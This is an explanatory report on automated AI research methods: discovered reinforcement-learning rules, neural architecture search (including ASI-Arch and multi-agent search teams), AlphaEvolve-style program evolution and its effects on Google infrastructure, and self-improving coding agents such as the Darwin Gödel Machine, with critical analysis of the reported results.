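DiscoRL uses a value function designed by people, whereas LPG had to learn its own substitute for one. DiscoRL's action values have the usual meaning, and their targets come from Retrace, a hand-designed formula that corrects for some of the experience having been generated by an older version of the policy. The meta-network also receives advantages, which measure how much better an action is than the agent's average choice. DiscoRL's additions to these human-designed parts are in y and z, which seem to carry information about such things as upcoming large rewards.

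People also decided that the rule should output targets, how to measure the distance to them, and what architecture the agent should have. They chose the games, and therefore the rewards. Even the outer loop needs a reinforcement learning method to estimate ∇_θ J(θ). LPG used the ordinary policy gradient, which makes actions more likely when they lead to more reward. LPG outperformed A2C, a close relative of that method, on most of its training tasks, so a discovered rule can outperform the kind of algorithm that trained it.

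### Independent tests

Google DeepMind's *DiscoRL* (2025) contains the weights of Disco103 and code for meta-training, but its only environments are versions of Catch, a simple game in which a paddle catches a falling object. The company does not maintain the code. David Silver and Junhyuk Oh, who worked on both LPG and DiscoRL, are now at Ineffable Intelligence, a startup valued at $5 billion. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders," hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, describes the startup as pursuing superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems.

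Outside researchers have mostly tested the released rule at small scale. Luo (2026), in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience*, used a new implementation whose outputs differed from the original's by less than 0.002%. In one set of experiments, Luo multiplied the rewards in the game Catch by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, and Disco103 learned it well at every factor. When Luo reset the rule's long-term memory to zero after each update, Disco103 succeeded only at factors of 1 and above. The memory apparently helps the rule adapt to small rewards, though the reset made no such difference on a miniature version of Breakout.

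Luo also reversed the controls of Catch halfway through training. Disco103 recovered much better than DQN, the neural-network version of Q-learning, but only because DQN was learning from a store of up to 100,000 past steps, many of them from before the reversal. When Luo reduced the store to match Disco103's, DQN came out slightly ahead, and when Luo emptied it at the reversal, DQN was clearly ahead.

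The ranking varied on other small tasks. Disco103 beat DQN in a version of Catch that never restarts and lost to it in a tracking task. All 30 of Luo's runs on full Atari Pong stayed near the worst possible score, but this is probably weak evidence about the rule. The runs were far shorter than the original ones, and the agent was probably broken, because after a million steps the first layer of its network did not respond to any of 18 test screens.

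Gaspard (2026), in *GREMLIN*, repeated the discovery procedure itself, starting from random weights. The training environments were sixteen artificial games in which random neural networks determine what happens next and how much reward the agent receives. After 225 million steps and about 616 GPU-hours, the new rule trained better agents than its random starting point on all 26 games tested, including six made by people. So the procedure works outside DeepMind, and training on random games can improve a rule. But the new rule did worse than DQN on all six human-made games. Gaspard could not tell whether the training games were too similar or the training was too short. The run used about 1/150 as much experience as Disco57.

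Disco103 beat DQN on two of the same six games, Qbert and Seaquest, and lost on the other four. Those losses included Breakout and Space Invaders, which were among the Atari games used to discover the rule. Gaspard's agents were small, received the console's memory contents instead of images, and trained for only 4 million steps, with five agents per game. These results don't contradict the score of 13.86, but they suggest that the rule's advantage depends on conditions closer to those in which it was discovered.

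Luo and Li (2026), in *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, used Disco103 to train an agent to cooperate with a partner that was also learning, a situation the rule's discovery never covered. In a short navigation task, the team's return rose by 1.07 during training. But when the researchers paired the trained agent with the original, untrained partner, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the gain depended on what the partner had learned.

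In the cooking game Overcooked, agents trained with MAPPO, a hand-designed method for teams, scored 18.5 with their usual partners but only 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with Disco103 scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners and got in their way much less often. This is an advantage in a setting very different from Atari, although the test used only one small kitchen.

### Use in language-model training

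Language models also learn by reinforcement, but with rules that people wrote. *Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (2026) names PPO and GRPO as the main ones, and both limit how far each update can shift the model's policy. In the announcement *I ported Google DeepMind's state of the art reinforcement learning rule*, the developer of *disco-torch* wrote about wanting to try Disco103 on language models but reported no language-model results.

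The rule doesn't fit language models well in its present form. Atari games have at most 18 actions, while a language model chooses among all the tokens (words and parts of words) in its vocabulary, often 100,000 or more. Disco103 requires 600 free predictions for every action, which would be 60 million numbers at each position in a text for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. It also requires a prediction of the next policy for every action, which would add another 10 billion numbers. A rule for language models would need a more compact set of predictions, and probably a new discovery run on text.

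## Automated search for model architectures

Architecture search changes the operations a network contains and how they connect, whereas learned optimizers and discovered reinforcement learning rules change how the network learns. A search usually trains hundreds or thousands of candidates and keeps the ones that score best.

### The space, the search and the estimate

Every architecture search needs a space of permitted designs, a strategy for choosing which design to try next, and a way to estimate how good each design is.

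Many searches use a cell space, in which people decide in advance that the network will be a stack of small repeated blocks, called cells, and leave only the inside of the cell to the search. DARTS, a widely used method from 2018, has cells with two inputs and four nodes. Each node takes two earlier outputs, applies one of seven operations (such as a small convolution) to each, and adds the results.

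The first node has only one possible pair of inputs. The second has 3, the third 6 and the fourth 10. For each pair there are 7 × 7 = 49 ways to choose the operations, so the number of possible cells is

(1 × 3 × 6 × 10) × 49⁴ = 180 × 5,764,801 ≈ 1.04 billion

DARTS designs two cells, one of which shrinks the image, so its search space contains about 10¹⁸ networks. Even if it designed only one cell, training every candidate for one hour would take about 118,000 GPU-years.

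The first well-known search strategy was reinforcement learning. A controller network generates a design as a series of choices, the system trains a model with that design, and the model's accuracy on held-out examples becomes the controller's reward. Evolutionary search instead keeps a population of designs, copies a good one, changes an operation or a connection, and trains the result.

DARTS uses gradients. It puts all the candidate operations on every connection at once and mixes their outputs:

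output = Σ pᵢ · oᵢ(x), where pᵢ = exp(αᵢ) / Σ exp(αⱼ)

Here x is the input, oᵢ is an operation and αᵢ is an adjustable number. With three operations and α values of 1, 0 and 0, the shares are 58%, 21% and 21%. DARTS alternates between training the network's weights on one set of images and adjusting the α values on another. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest shares and drops the rest. This relaxation turns a choice among separate designs into a smooth optimization problem. But the final network isn't the mixture that DARTS trained, and it can perform worse than expected from the mixture's results.

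Researchers also need to avoid training every candidate in full. They can stop training early and extrapolate the learning curve, let all candidates share the weights of one large network, or calculate a rough score from an untrained network. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of about a thousand papers, notes that the same shortcuts can make random search highly competitive.

### From NASNet to Primer

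Barret Zoph and Quoc Le of Google started the modern wave of architecture search in 2016 with a reinforcement learning system that ran on 800 GPUs for 28 days. Their next system, NASNet (2017), saved compute by designing small building blocks, called cells, on the tiny images of CIFAR-10. It then stacked more copies of them for ImageNet, a standard test with much larger images. NASNet reached 82.7% accuracy on ImageNet, 1.2 points above the best published human design. In 2018 another Google team used evolution to search the same space, and its AmoebaNet reached 83.9% when scaled up.

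DARTS needed far less computation for its search than NASNet. Its best cell had a 2.76% error rate on CIFAR-10 after about four GPU-days, while NASNet had reached 2.65% after about 2,000.

Google researchers then turned to the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. The Evolved Transformer (2019) came from an evolutionary search that started with the human design. On English-to-German translation, it matched the quality of a large Transformer while using 37.6% fewer parameters. For Primer (2021), the team had the search combine basic mathematical operations instead of choosing from preset layers, so it could change the layers themselves. Most of Primer's benefit came from two small changes: squaring the output of the ReLU units and adding a short convolution inside attention. The team reported that, at 500 million parameters, Primer needed a quarter of the training compute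 its baseline did.

### How much the search contributed

*Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search* (Li, 2019) compared random search, which picks designs at random, with ENAS, then a leading method, on a language task and on CIFAR-10. Random search with early stopping did at least as well as ENAS on both. When the candidates shared weights, random search produced the best architecture-search result on the language task up to that time.

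Random search can do well if experts have filled the space with good designs. The best of k random designs will, on average, fall in about the top 100/k percent of the space, so the best of 100 will fall in about the top 1%, which may be almost as good as the very best. Much of the credit for the early successes therefore belongs to the people who designed the space. *Best Practices for Scientific Research on Neural Architecture Search* (2019) criticized many papers for leaving out a comparison with random search, which would have shown how much their results depended on the space.

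Random search has limits. *Neural Predictor for Neural Architecture Search* (2019) tested it on NAS-Bench-101, a public collection of small networks with known accuracies. The best of 2,000 random designs averaged 93.66% accuracy, compared with 94.18% for the best network in the collection. Random search also does worse in large spaces that people have engineered less carefully. Those spaces are the most likely to contain unfamiliar designs, so the critique applies better to the cell spaces of 2018 than to architecture search in general. Still, *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search* (2026), a review, reports that random search often matches or beats structured methods at a fixed budget.

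Another difficulty was that an architecture that worked well in one setting might not work well in another, which affected human designs too. In 2021, Sharan Narang and colleagues at Google reimplemented many published changes to the Transformer in one codebase and found that most gave no meaningful improvement. In 2022, Yi Tay and colleagues compared ten architectures across a range of sizes and found that the best at one size was often not the best at another.

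### Candidates written as code

Language models can write a candidate architecture as a complete program, so researchers no longer have to list the permitted operations. In *Language Modeling by Language Models* (2025), a system with access to the research literature produced 1,062 new language-model designs and trained them at sizes from 14 million to 350 million parameters.

*EvoTreeNAD* (Yu, Jiu and colleagues, 2026) designs image networks given only the task, the data and the scoring, without a starting design. One agent proposes a design or a change, another writes the code, and the system stores every result in a family tree. To choose which branch to extend, it averages the best scores in each branch, so it can keep extending a promising branch even after many designs in it fail. Its designs reached a 2.05% error rate on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.76% for DARTS, although differences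 in training may account for some of the gap.

When a language model searches for architectures, human ideas still influence the search through the model's training. The systems with the largest reported results also give the model papers to consult.

### ASI-Arch

ASI-Arch, from a group in Shanghai, searches for better forms of linear attention. Ordinary attention compares each token with every earlier one, so its cost grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention stores the earlier text in a memory of fixed size. DeltaNet, the human design that ASI-Arch started from, uses a matrix S and this update:

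S ← S + β · (v − S·k) · kᵀ

For each token, the model computes a key k (an address), a value v to store there, and a writing strength β. The memory S already returns S·k for that key, so the rule adds only the difference between v and S·k, scaled by β. For example, if the memory returns 3, the value is 5 and β is 0.5, the memory will return 4 afterward, provided the key has length 1. To read the memory, the model multiplies S by a query.

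In each round of ASI-Arch, a language model receives records of five earlier experiments and relevant ideas from nearly 100 papers, and writes a new attention layer. Other agents check the code, train the model and analyze the result. The score combines training loss, benchmark accuracy and a language model's rating of the design. If a candidate's loss is more than 10% below DeltaNet's, the system discards it, on the assumption that the candidate has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict.

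In *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran 1,773 experiments with models of about 20 million parameters, and 1,350 designs beat DeltaNet. This was a weak test, since about three-quarters of the candidates passed it. Some of those designs may have won because they were larger. The first version of the paper reports that most candidates had 400 to 600 million parameters, apparently at the settings that give DeltaNet 340 million.

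The team then trained the more promising designs at 340 million parameters. The paper's July 2025 version reports about 400 of these runs and 106 "state-of-the-art" designs, while the October 2026 revision reports about 150 runs and 105 designs. In both versions, the team chose five finalists for longer training. All five send information along several paths, such as a short-range convolution and the DeltaNet memory, and use learned gates to control how much each path contributes.

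The first version, titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, also announced "the first empirical scaling law for scientific discovery". The evidence was that the total number of successful designs rose roughly linearly with GPU hours. The revision has a plainer title and no scaling law in its abstract, but still describes the number of discoveries as growing almost linearly. A steady success rate is enough to produce this growth. If 6% of trials beat a fixed baseline, as they did here, doubling the trials will roughly double the successes, even if the best design never improves.

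### ASI-Evolve and the larger tests

ASI-Evolve is a more general system from the same group, which also used it to clean training data and design reinforcement learning rules for language models. On architecture, *ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) reports the same 1,773 rounds and 105 designs, and its results table is identical to the one in the revised ASI-Arch paper, so it is not an independent replication.

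The best of the five finalists in the table, FusionGatedFIRNet, beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.97 points across 14 accuracy tests at 1.3 billion parameters. Mamba2, a strong human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points. The claim that the machine-found gain was nearly three times as large comes from comparing these two margins.

The first ASI-Arch paper had tested the same five designs at 340 million parameters, on eight of the same tests. Putting the two sets of results together gives these leads over DeltaNet, in percentage points:

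| Design | 340M parameters, eight tests used in the search | 1.3B parameters, same eight tests | 1.3B parameters, six held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| PathGateFusionNet | +1.97 | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| ContentSharpRouter | +1.80 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| FusionGatedFIRNet | +1.75 | +1.52 | +0.25 |
| HierGateNet | +1.70 | +0.83 | +0.66 |
| AdaMultiPathGateNet | +1.64 | −0.02 | +0.19 |
| Mamba2 (human design) | +1.30 | +0.71 | −0.13 |

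On the tests used in the search, the five designs led Mamba2 by about half a point on average at the smaller size and by less than a tenth of a point at the larger one. PathGateFusionNet ranked first among the five at the smaller size and second at the larger. On the held-out tests, the machine-found designs did slightly better than Mamba2, and the best overall design led DeltaNet by only a quarter of a point.

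Part of PathGateFusionNet's lead over DeltaNet at 340 million parameters was probably luck. On a test of yes-or-no questions, DeltaNet scored 52%, while every other model scored between 58% and 61%. That test accounts for about half of the lead.

The larger models also trained on more text, so their size may not be the only reason for the smaller gains. How much text they used is unclear, because the revised ASI-Arch paper reports 15 billion tokens and ASI-Evolve reports 100 billion for the same results. The higher figure looks more plausible, because the models predicted text about as well as similarly sized models that other researchers trained on 100 billion tokens.

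The finalists also take 18% to 32% longer to train than DeltaNet, according to the revised ASI-Arch paper. DeltaNet could process more text in the same training time, which might cancel some of the finalists' gain. Xu, Mi and colleagues acknowledge that their system designs attention mechanisms without writing optimized kernels for them, and that its designs may not be as fast as the best human ones.

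### A team of sixteen agents

Liu, An and colleagues (October 2026) dealt with several of these problems in *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*. They gave sixteen copies of GPT-6 Astra different scientific backgrounds, such as Bayesian filtering and dynamical systems. The agents kept private notes but shared their experimental results. In each of 80 iterations, one agent proposed a design, two reviewers checked it, and a separate agent wrote the code. A scheduling rule favored agents whose recent ideas had worked but also gave the others chances.

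This search worked much more like a human research group than a blind search, and it needed far fewer trials. The team evaluated 63 candidates at 150 million parameters. Every model received the same training compute, so designs that used more compute per token were trained on less text. The team rejected any design that took at least 1.2 times as long per step as the baseline.

The baseline was Gated DeltaNet-2, a recent human refinement of DeltaNet. The winning design, Context-First DeltaNet, supplements the memory matrix with a vector that contributes the same information to every query, whereas the matrix's contribution depends on the query. When the combined prediction is wrong, the model first corrects the vector, then updates the matrix to fit the remaining error. An earlier proposal corrected the matrix first, which helped text prediction but hurt reasoning and retrieval. An agent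 with a background in predictive representations then reversed the order.

Liu and colleagues then trained the winner and the baseline at 1.3 billion parameters:

| Measure | 150M: baseline | 150M: new design | 1.3B: baseline | 1.3B: new design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText perplexity (lower is better) | 34.93 | 33.84 | 16.05 | 15.74 |
| Common-sense reasoning, % | 43.60 | 43.29 | 52.65 | 54.53 |
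| Synthetic retrieval, % | 25.79 | 29.76 | 66.86 | 67.29 |

The new design had lower perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word, at both sizes. Its retrieval gain over the baseline shrank from 4.0 points at the smaller size to 0.4 at the larger, while its reasoning score went from slightly below the baseline to 1.9 points above it. The reasoning gain partly reflects a weak baseline, since the original Gated DeltaNet scored 53.73% at the larger size, a point above the successor used as the baseline.

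The quick retrieval test used during the search exaggerated the improvement even at 150 million parameters. It showed a rise from 28.9% to 50.0%, while the full test showed a rise of 4 points.

When the researchers repeated the search with text prediction as the only goal, the winning architecture had much lower perplexity on one of two text collections but did worse on the other three measures.

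They also tested how the team was organized. The full team's best score was 1.04, on a scale where the baseline is 0. The best score was 0.54 without scientific backgrounds, 0.56 without private notes, and 0.76 when agents took fixed turns. These differences are large, but each comes from comparing single searches, and earlier experience with repeated evolutionary runs is a reason to be careful about such rankings.

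### Why small winners fade

Chance is probably the most common reason. During its first stage, ASI-Arch used only 500 questions from each benchmark. At an accuracy near 40%, the random error on one score is about two points, and averaging seven benchmarks reduces it only to nearly one point. Many of the published gains at 20 million parameters are smaller than that. Some of the highest scores among more than a thousand candidates will therefore be due to luck.

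One ASI-Arch design, HyenaMAFR, beat Gated DeltaNet by 4.09 points at 20 million parameters but by only 1.28 at 340 million. Another, OutputAwareMultiScaleRouter, increased its lead from 0.43 points to 2.48 between the same two sizes. The 20-million-parameter test was useful for removing bad designs, but it seems to have been a poor guide to which good design would be best.

A gain can also be real and still disappear. A new component may supply something that a small model lacks but a larger model learns for itself. In that case the two designs have different loss curves, which researchers often describe by

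L(C) = L∞ + a · C^(−b)

Here C is training compute, L∞ is the loss that no amount of compute would remove, and a and b determine how quickly the rest declines. Suppose the baseline follows 2.00 + 1.50 · C^(−0.15) and the new design follows 2.05 + 1.40 · C^(−0.15):

| Compute | Baseline loss | New design's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.45 |
| 100 | 2.75 | 2.75 |
| 10,000 | 2.38 | 2.40 |

A single small experiment would pick the new design, although it is the worse choice for a large model.

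*ArchSpace* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a public platform that appeared in November 2026, tests for this by asking contributors to train a new design and its baseline at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ operations, and fit a curve to each. The version that uses the least compute keeps the baseline's model sizes and learning rates. The most thorough version searches for new ones, which matters for an unusual design because the baseline's settings may not suit it. Contributors then train a model with a billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens to see whether the gain holds at this larger scale. They must also report failed trials, so readers can judge how much selection went into a winning design.

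Wang and colleagues checked the method by predicting the loss of two existing human designs at up to about ten times the largest budget on the ladder. The predictions were within 0.5%, but many architectural gains are about that small. For instance, Context-First DeltaNet's better perplexity on WikiText at 1.3 billion parameters amounts to a 0.7% lower loss. The ladder should identify designs whose advantage is clearly fading, but it will be less reliable when designs perform similarly. So far, the published results cover only the two human designs and no machine-found ones.

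### Use in frontier models

No frontier model is publicly known to use an architecture that an automated search found. This is weak evidence that none does, because developers disclose little. Wang and colleagues point out that even companies that release their models rarely explain which ideas they tried and which succeeded.

Smaller contributions are easier to find. In 2017, Google ran an automated search over activation functions, the simple curves that networks apply to their internal values. The search selected x · sigmoid(x), which other researchers had proposed independently. The function is now part of SwiGLU, a human-designed layer in Llama and many other open language models. In 2025, Nvidia used automated search to decide, layer by layer, which parts of Meta's Llama 3.1 to remove or shrink, reducing the model from 405 billion parameters to 253 billion.

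Three of every four attention layers in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 are Gated DeltaNet layers, a form of linear attention that people designed. A machine-found design could replace them if it kept its advantage at full scale and ran as fast.

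## Evolving programs with language models

In ASI-Arch, a language model writes candidate architectures as code, and the better ones go back into its prompt as examples. The same loop works on any program a computer can score, such as a data-center scheduler, a kernel or the code of an AI agent. People must supply a working initial program and an evaluator, which is the automatic test that scores each candidate.

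### The loop, step by step

In simplified form, evolutionary program search looks like this:

```
archive = {starting program: its scores}

repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose_programs(archive)
    prompt = build_prompt(instructions, examples, parent)
    edit = language_model(prompt)
    child = apply_edit(parent, edit)
    scores = evaluator(child)
    archive.add(child, scores)

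return the best program in the archive
```

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's system carries out these steps. The user first marks the parts of the starting program that the search may change. Those parts can be crude, such as a function that always returns the same number, as long as the whole program runs. In each round, the system draws a parent program from the archive, along with several other earlier programs as examples.

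The prompt contains these programs and their scores, along with instructions and any background the user provides, such as equations or research papers. The language model replies with edits in a fixed format, each quoting a passage of the old code and giving its replacement.

The white paper illustrates this with a program that trains an image classifier. The parent version reaches 86.2% accuracy, and the prompt also shows an earlier version that reached 79.6%. The model proposes increasing the number of main blocks in the network from three to six and replacing the Adam optimizer with AdamW, which it describes as generally better. Any machine-learning researcher might suggest the same changes. The process differs from human research mainly in that the system can test thousands of such suggestions, including many that a person wouldn't bother to try.

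The evaluator then runs the child program. Because some tests take a lot of computing, AlphaEvolve can start with easy ones and drop programs that fail them. It can also ask a language model to grade qualities that are hard to express as a formula, such as simplicity. A full test may take around 100 hours of computing. The system spreads this work over many machines because a slow test delays every later generation.

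### Keeping variety

A search that always edits its best program can get stuck when every small change makes that program worse, even if a very different design would be better. AlphaEvolve's archive combines two older ideas for avoiding this. The first, MAP-Elites, sorts programs into cells according to characteristics such as length and keeps the best program in each cell. The archive can then keep a short program that scores 0.70 as well as a long one that scores 0.80. The second divides the population into "islands" that evolve separately and only occasionally exchange programs, so one early success can't take over the whole search.

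The system also adds variety by using two models and can randomly change the wording of its prompts. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produces many proposals, while the larger Gemini 2.0 Pro produces fewer but better ones. Novikov and colleagues found that optimizing several scores often helps even when the user cares about only one. They suspect programs that do well on different scores also work differently, which gives the models more varied examples to learn from.

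*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that open-source systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve followed AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve adds a filter that favors novel programs. According to Sakana AI, it solved difficult optimization problems with only 150 samples. It also produced a new loss function for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many subnetworks. The function helps spread work evenly among the subnetworks.

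### From genetic programming to AlphaEvolve

Genetic programming already had a population, an evaluator and selection, but its method of editing programs was weak. People had to write the rules for changing and combining programs, and such rules take little account of what the code does. Lehman and colleagues' bug-repair experiment showed that a language model can make much better edits.

Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which Romera-Paredes and colleagues described in *Nature* in January 2024, used a language model to write new versions of a single function. Novikov and colleagues compare it with AlphaEvolve:

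| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | One Python function, up to 10–20 lines | Whole files, up to hundreds of lines, in any language |
| Language model | Small; a larger one did not help | Frontier models; stronger ones help |
| Prompt | Earlier solutions | Earlier solutions, detailed feedback and background |
| Proposals per search | Millions | Thousands |
| Time to test one proposal | Up to 20 minutes on one CPU | Hours, on many accelerators at once |
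| Scores optimized | One | One or several |

Needing fewer proposals is especially important in AI development, where testing an idea may mean training a model. If each test took 100 hours of computing, a million proposals would take 100 million hours, while 2,000 would take 200,000. That is still a lot of computing, but a big company can afford it.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The method can be applied repeatedly to multiply larger matrices. The previous best method of this kind came from Volker Strassen's work in 1969 and needs 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve started from a standard search program and improved its optimizer, loss function and other parts, and the improved program then found the new method. Across 14 matrix sizes, AlphaEvolve's programs beat the best known results.

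The researchers also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. Outside mathematicians suggested most of the problems on which AlphaEvolve made discoveries, and advised the researchers on how to formulate them.

### Which parts of AlphaEvolve help

Novikov and colleagues removed the components one at a time to find out what each contributed. They tested this on matrix multiplication and on the kissing number problem, the problem of finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one.

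| Component removed | What the reduced system did | Tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Gave the model the same starting program every time | Both problems |
| Context | Left problem-specific background out of the prompt | Both problems |
| Prompt evolution | Stopped improving its own instructions | Matrix multiplication |
| Editing of the whole file | Changed only the loss function | Matrix multiplication |
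| The stronger model | Used only a small model | Matrix multiplication |

Every removal made the results worse, on average over three runs. But the version without evolution didn't use earlier programs at all, so these tests don't show whether AlphaEvolve needs such an elaborate archive. Gideoni and colleagues' simple baseline, which reuses earlier programs regardless of their scores, would have been a harder test. The ablations also covered only mathematics, so they don't show which components mattered for AlphaEvolve's work on Google's infrastructure.

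### Effects on AI development at Google

Google's data centers assign computing jobs to machines with a system named Borg. A machine wastes capacity if, for example, it runs out of memory while some of its processors are idle. AlphaEvolve found a new formula for ranking the machines that could take a job:

score = −(c + m + m/c + c/m)

Here c is the share of the machine's free processor capacity that the job needs, and m is the share of its free memory. The sum of the last two terms is smallest when c and m are equal, so machines score higher when the job would use up both resources in similar proportions. A machine scores −3 if the job needs half of each, and −5.8 if the job needs half the free processor capacity but only a tenth of the free memory, so Borg ranks the first machine higher.

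Google tested the formula on recent workloads that the search had not seen, then introduced it across its data centers, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources. Google chose it over a system trained by deep reinforcement learning because the formula performed better and is short enough for engineers to read, debug and predict.

A second search sped up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini. The kernel divides large matrices into blocks, and the best block size depends on the shape of the matrices and the chip. AlphaEvolve developed a rule for choosing the size using half of a collection of real matrix shapes, with the other half kept for testing. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the experts' rule and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. The rule changed only how the chip divides the work, so this gain does not come from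 the new 48-multiplication method.

The search also saved engineers' time, though Google's accounts differ on how much. The old process took several months of work according to the white paper, but weeks according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), the announcement published at the same time. In both accounts, the new process takes days.

AlphaEvolve removed unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit, and Google adopted the change for an upcoming TPU after its designers had checked it. Automated tools used later in the design process independently found the same improvement, so the chip would probably have had it anyway, and AlphaEvolve's contribution was to find it earlier.

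*AlphaEvolve* (Google DeepMind, May 2026) reports that Google now regularly uses the AlphaEvolve system to design its next generation of TPUs. The system also took two days, instead of months, to find better rules for deciding which data to keep in a fast memory cache. Other searches cut the extra data written by Google's Spanner database by 20% and the storage taken up by software by nearly 9%. Google does not report how much any of this speeds up AI development as a whole.

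In the same update, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean says AlphaEvolve proposed a TPU circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into the chip. If Dean means the 2025 circuit, his description is hard to reconcile with the white paper, which calls that change a simple rewrite.

AlphaEvolve became generally available to Google Cloud customers in July 2026. The launch announcement, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud* (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, 2026), quotes the payments company Klarna, which used the system on one of its largest machine-learning training pipelines. Over three weeks, AlphaEvolve tried nearly 6,000 programs, doubled the pipeline's throughput and improved the model. This gain is much larger than the one for Gemini, possibly because Klarna's code had more room for improvement. However, Google chose which customers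 to quote and gives no details about the original pipeline.

### How much a local speedup is worth

The two figures for the Gemini kernel, 23% and 1%, make it possible to estimate how much of the training time the kernel used. A program that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 1/1.23, or 81.3%, of the original time, so it saves 18.7%. If p is the kernel's share of the total training time, then

p × 0.187 = 0.01, so p ≈ 0.053

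The kernel therefore took about 5% of training time. This estimate is rough because Google appears to have rounded the total saving to 1%. The actual saving could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, which would put the kernel's share between about 3% and 8%.

In general, making a component s times as fast saves a fraction p × (1 − 1/s) of the total time. Computer scientists know this limit as Amdahl's law:

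| Component's share of training | 1.23 times as fast | Twice as fast | Takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% saved | 2.5% saved | 5% saved |
| 50% | 9.3% saved | 25% saved | 50% saved |

Even a kernel that took no time to run would have cut Gemini's training time by only about 5%. Repeating the speedup also saves slightly less each time. After the first speedup, the kernel takes about 4.4% of the shorter training run, so another 23% speedup would save 0.8%. Halving the total training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%. Automated search makes a long series of small gains more practical, but each new component needs a reliable evaluator, and the largest components are likely to be optimized first.

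Gemini is also the model inside AlphaEvolve, so an AI system helped to speed up its own training. But a 1% saving in training time does not by itself make Gemini any better at proposing programs. Google could use the saved time for more training. 1% more compute lowers the reducible part of the loss by only about 0.15% on the illustrative loss curves used above for architectures, where the exponent is 0.15.

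### Recursive's training results

A search avoids this dilution if its evaluator measures the whole training run. In June 2026, the startup Recursive released results from an automated research system on two such tasks, along with a kernel benchmark. The training results come from Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research*:

| Task | Previous best | Recursive |
|---|---|---|
| NanoChat: train the best small language model on a small compute budget | 0.9372 bits per byte | 0.9109 bits per byte |
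| NanoGPT speedrun: reach a validation loss of 3.28 as fast as possible | 79.7 seconds | 77.5 seconds |

Bits per byte measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Both results are about 2.8% lower than the previous best, but the NanoChat improvement is much more valuable. Reducing loss further usually takes a lot of extra training, and Recursive calculates that its method reaches the old NanoChat loss 1.3 times as fast. That would save 23% of the training time, compared with 2.8% on the speedrun.

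Amazon, which signed a $410 million computing deal with Recursive, quoted one of its executives as saying the results "outpaced years of community-driven optimization". Recursive did beat the speedrun record, which was the result of two years of human work, but only by 2.2 seconds.

Recursive chose these tasks because they have clear scores, vary relatively little between runs and allow evaluators that are hard to exploit, features that also make them unusual research problems. It is also unclear whether improvements to such short training runs would help large models. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* used a related speedrun to test 18 frontier models in 153 runs, some lasting eight days. Its researchers doubt that methods developed this way necessarily scale or that developers would use them for real models. The shrinking advantage of new optimizers in Wen and colleagues'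 tests supports this doubt.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent can also search for improvements to its own code. Schmidhuber proposed a theoretical version, the Gödel machine, which would change its code only after proving that the change was beneficial. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI agents, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced the proof with a coding benchmark.

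The first agent was a language model with two simple tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or replacing whole files. The search changed only the code around the model, whose weights stayed fixed. In each of 80 rounds, a parent agent examined the records of its own benchmark attempts, proposed a new feature and added it to its code to produce a child agent. The child joined the archive if it ran and could still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

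The system favors agents with high scores and few children when it chooses parents. For example, if an agent's chance of selection were proportional to its score divided by one more than its number of children, an agent with a score of 50% and four children would have a weight of 0.10, and one with a score of 30% and one child would have a weight of 0.15. The lower-scoring agent would be more likely to be chosen because the search has explored it less. Every agent in the archive keeps some chance of selection.

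The researchers ran separate searches on SWE-bench, which consists of tasks in existing Python codebases, and Polyglot, which has programming exercises in several languages. They then tested the best agents in other conditions:

| Test | First agent | Best agent found |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, the 50 tasks used in the search | 14.0% | 38.0% |
| Polyglot, full benchmark | 14.2% | 30.7% |
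| SWE-bench agent, tested on Polyglot | 14.2% | 28.9% |
| Polyglot agent, tested on SWE-bench | 20.0% | 24.5% |
| SWE-bench agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench agent with o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

The drop from 38.0% to 30.7% on Polyglot is probably partly due to luck in selecting the winner, since the search used only 50 tasks. But even the lower score is more than twice that of the first agent. The agent from the SWE-bench search did almost as well on Polyglot as the agent designed for it, which is strong evidence of a general improvement. The reverse test is weaker evidence, because the Polyglot agent gained only 4.5 points on SWE-bench, while the agent from the SWE-bench search gained 30.

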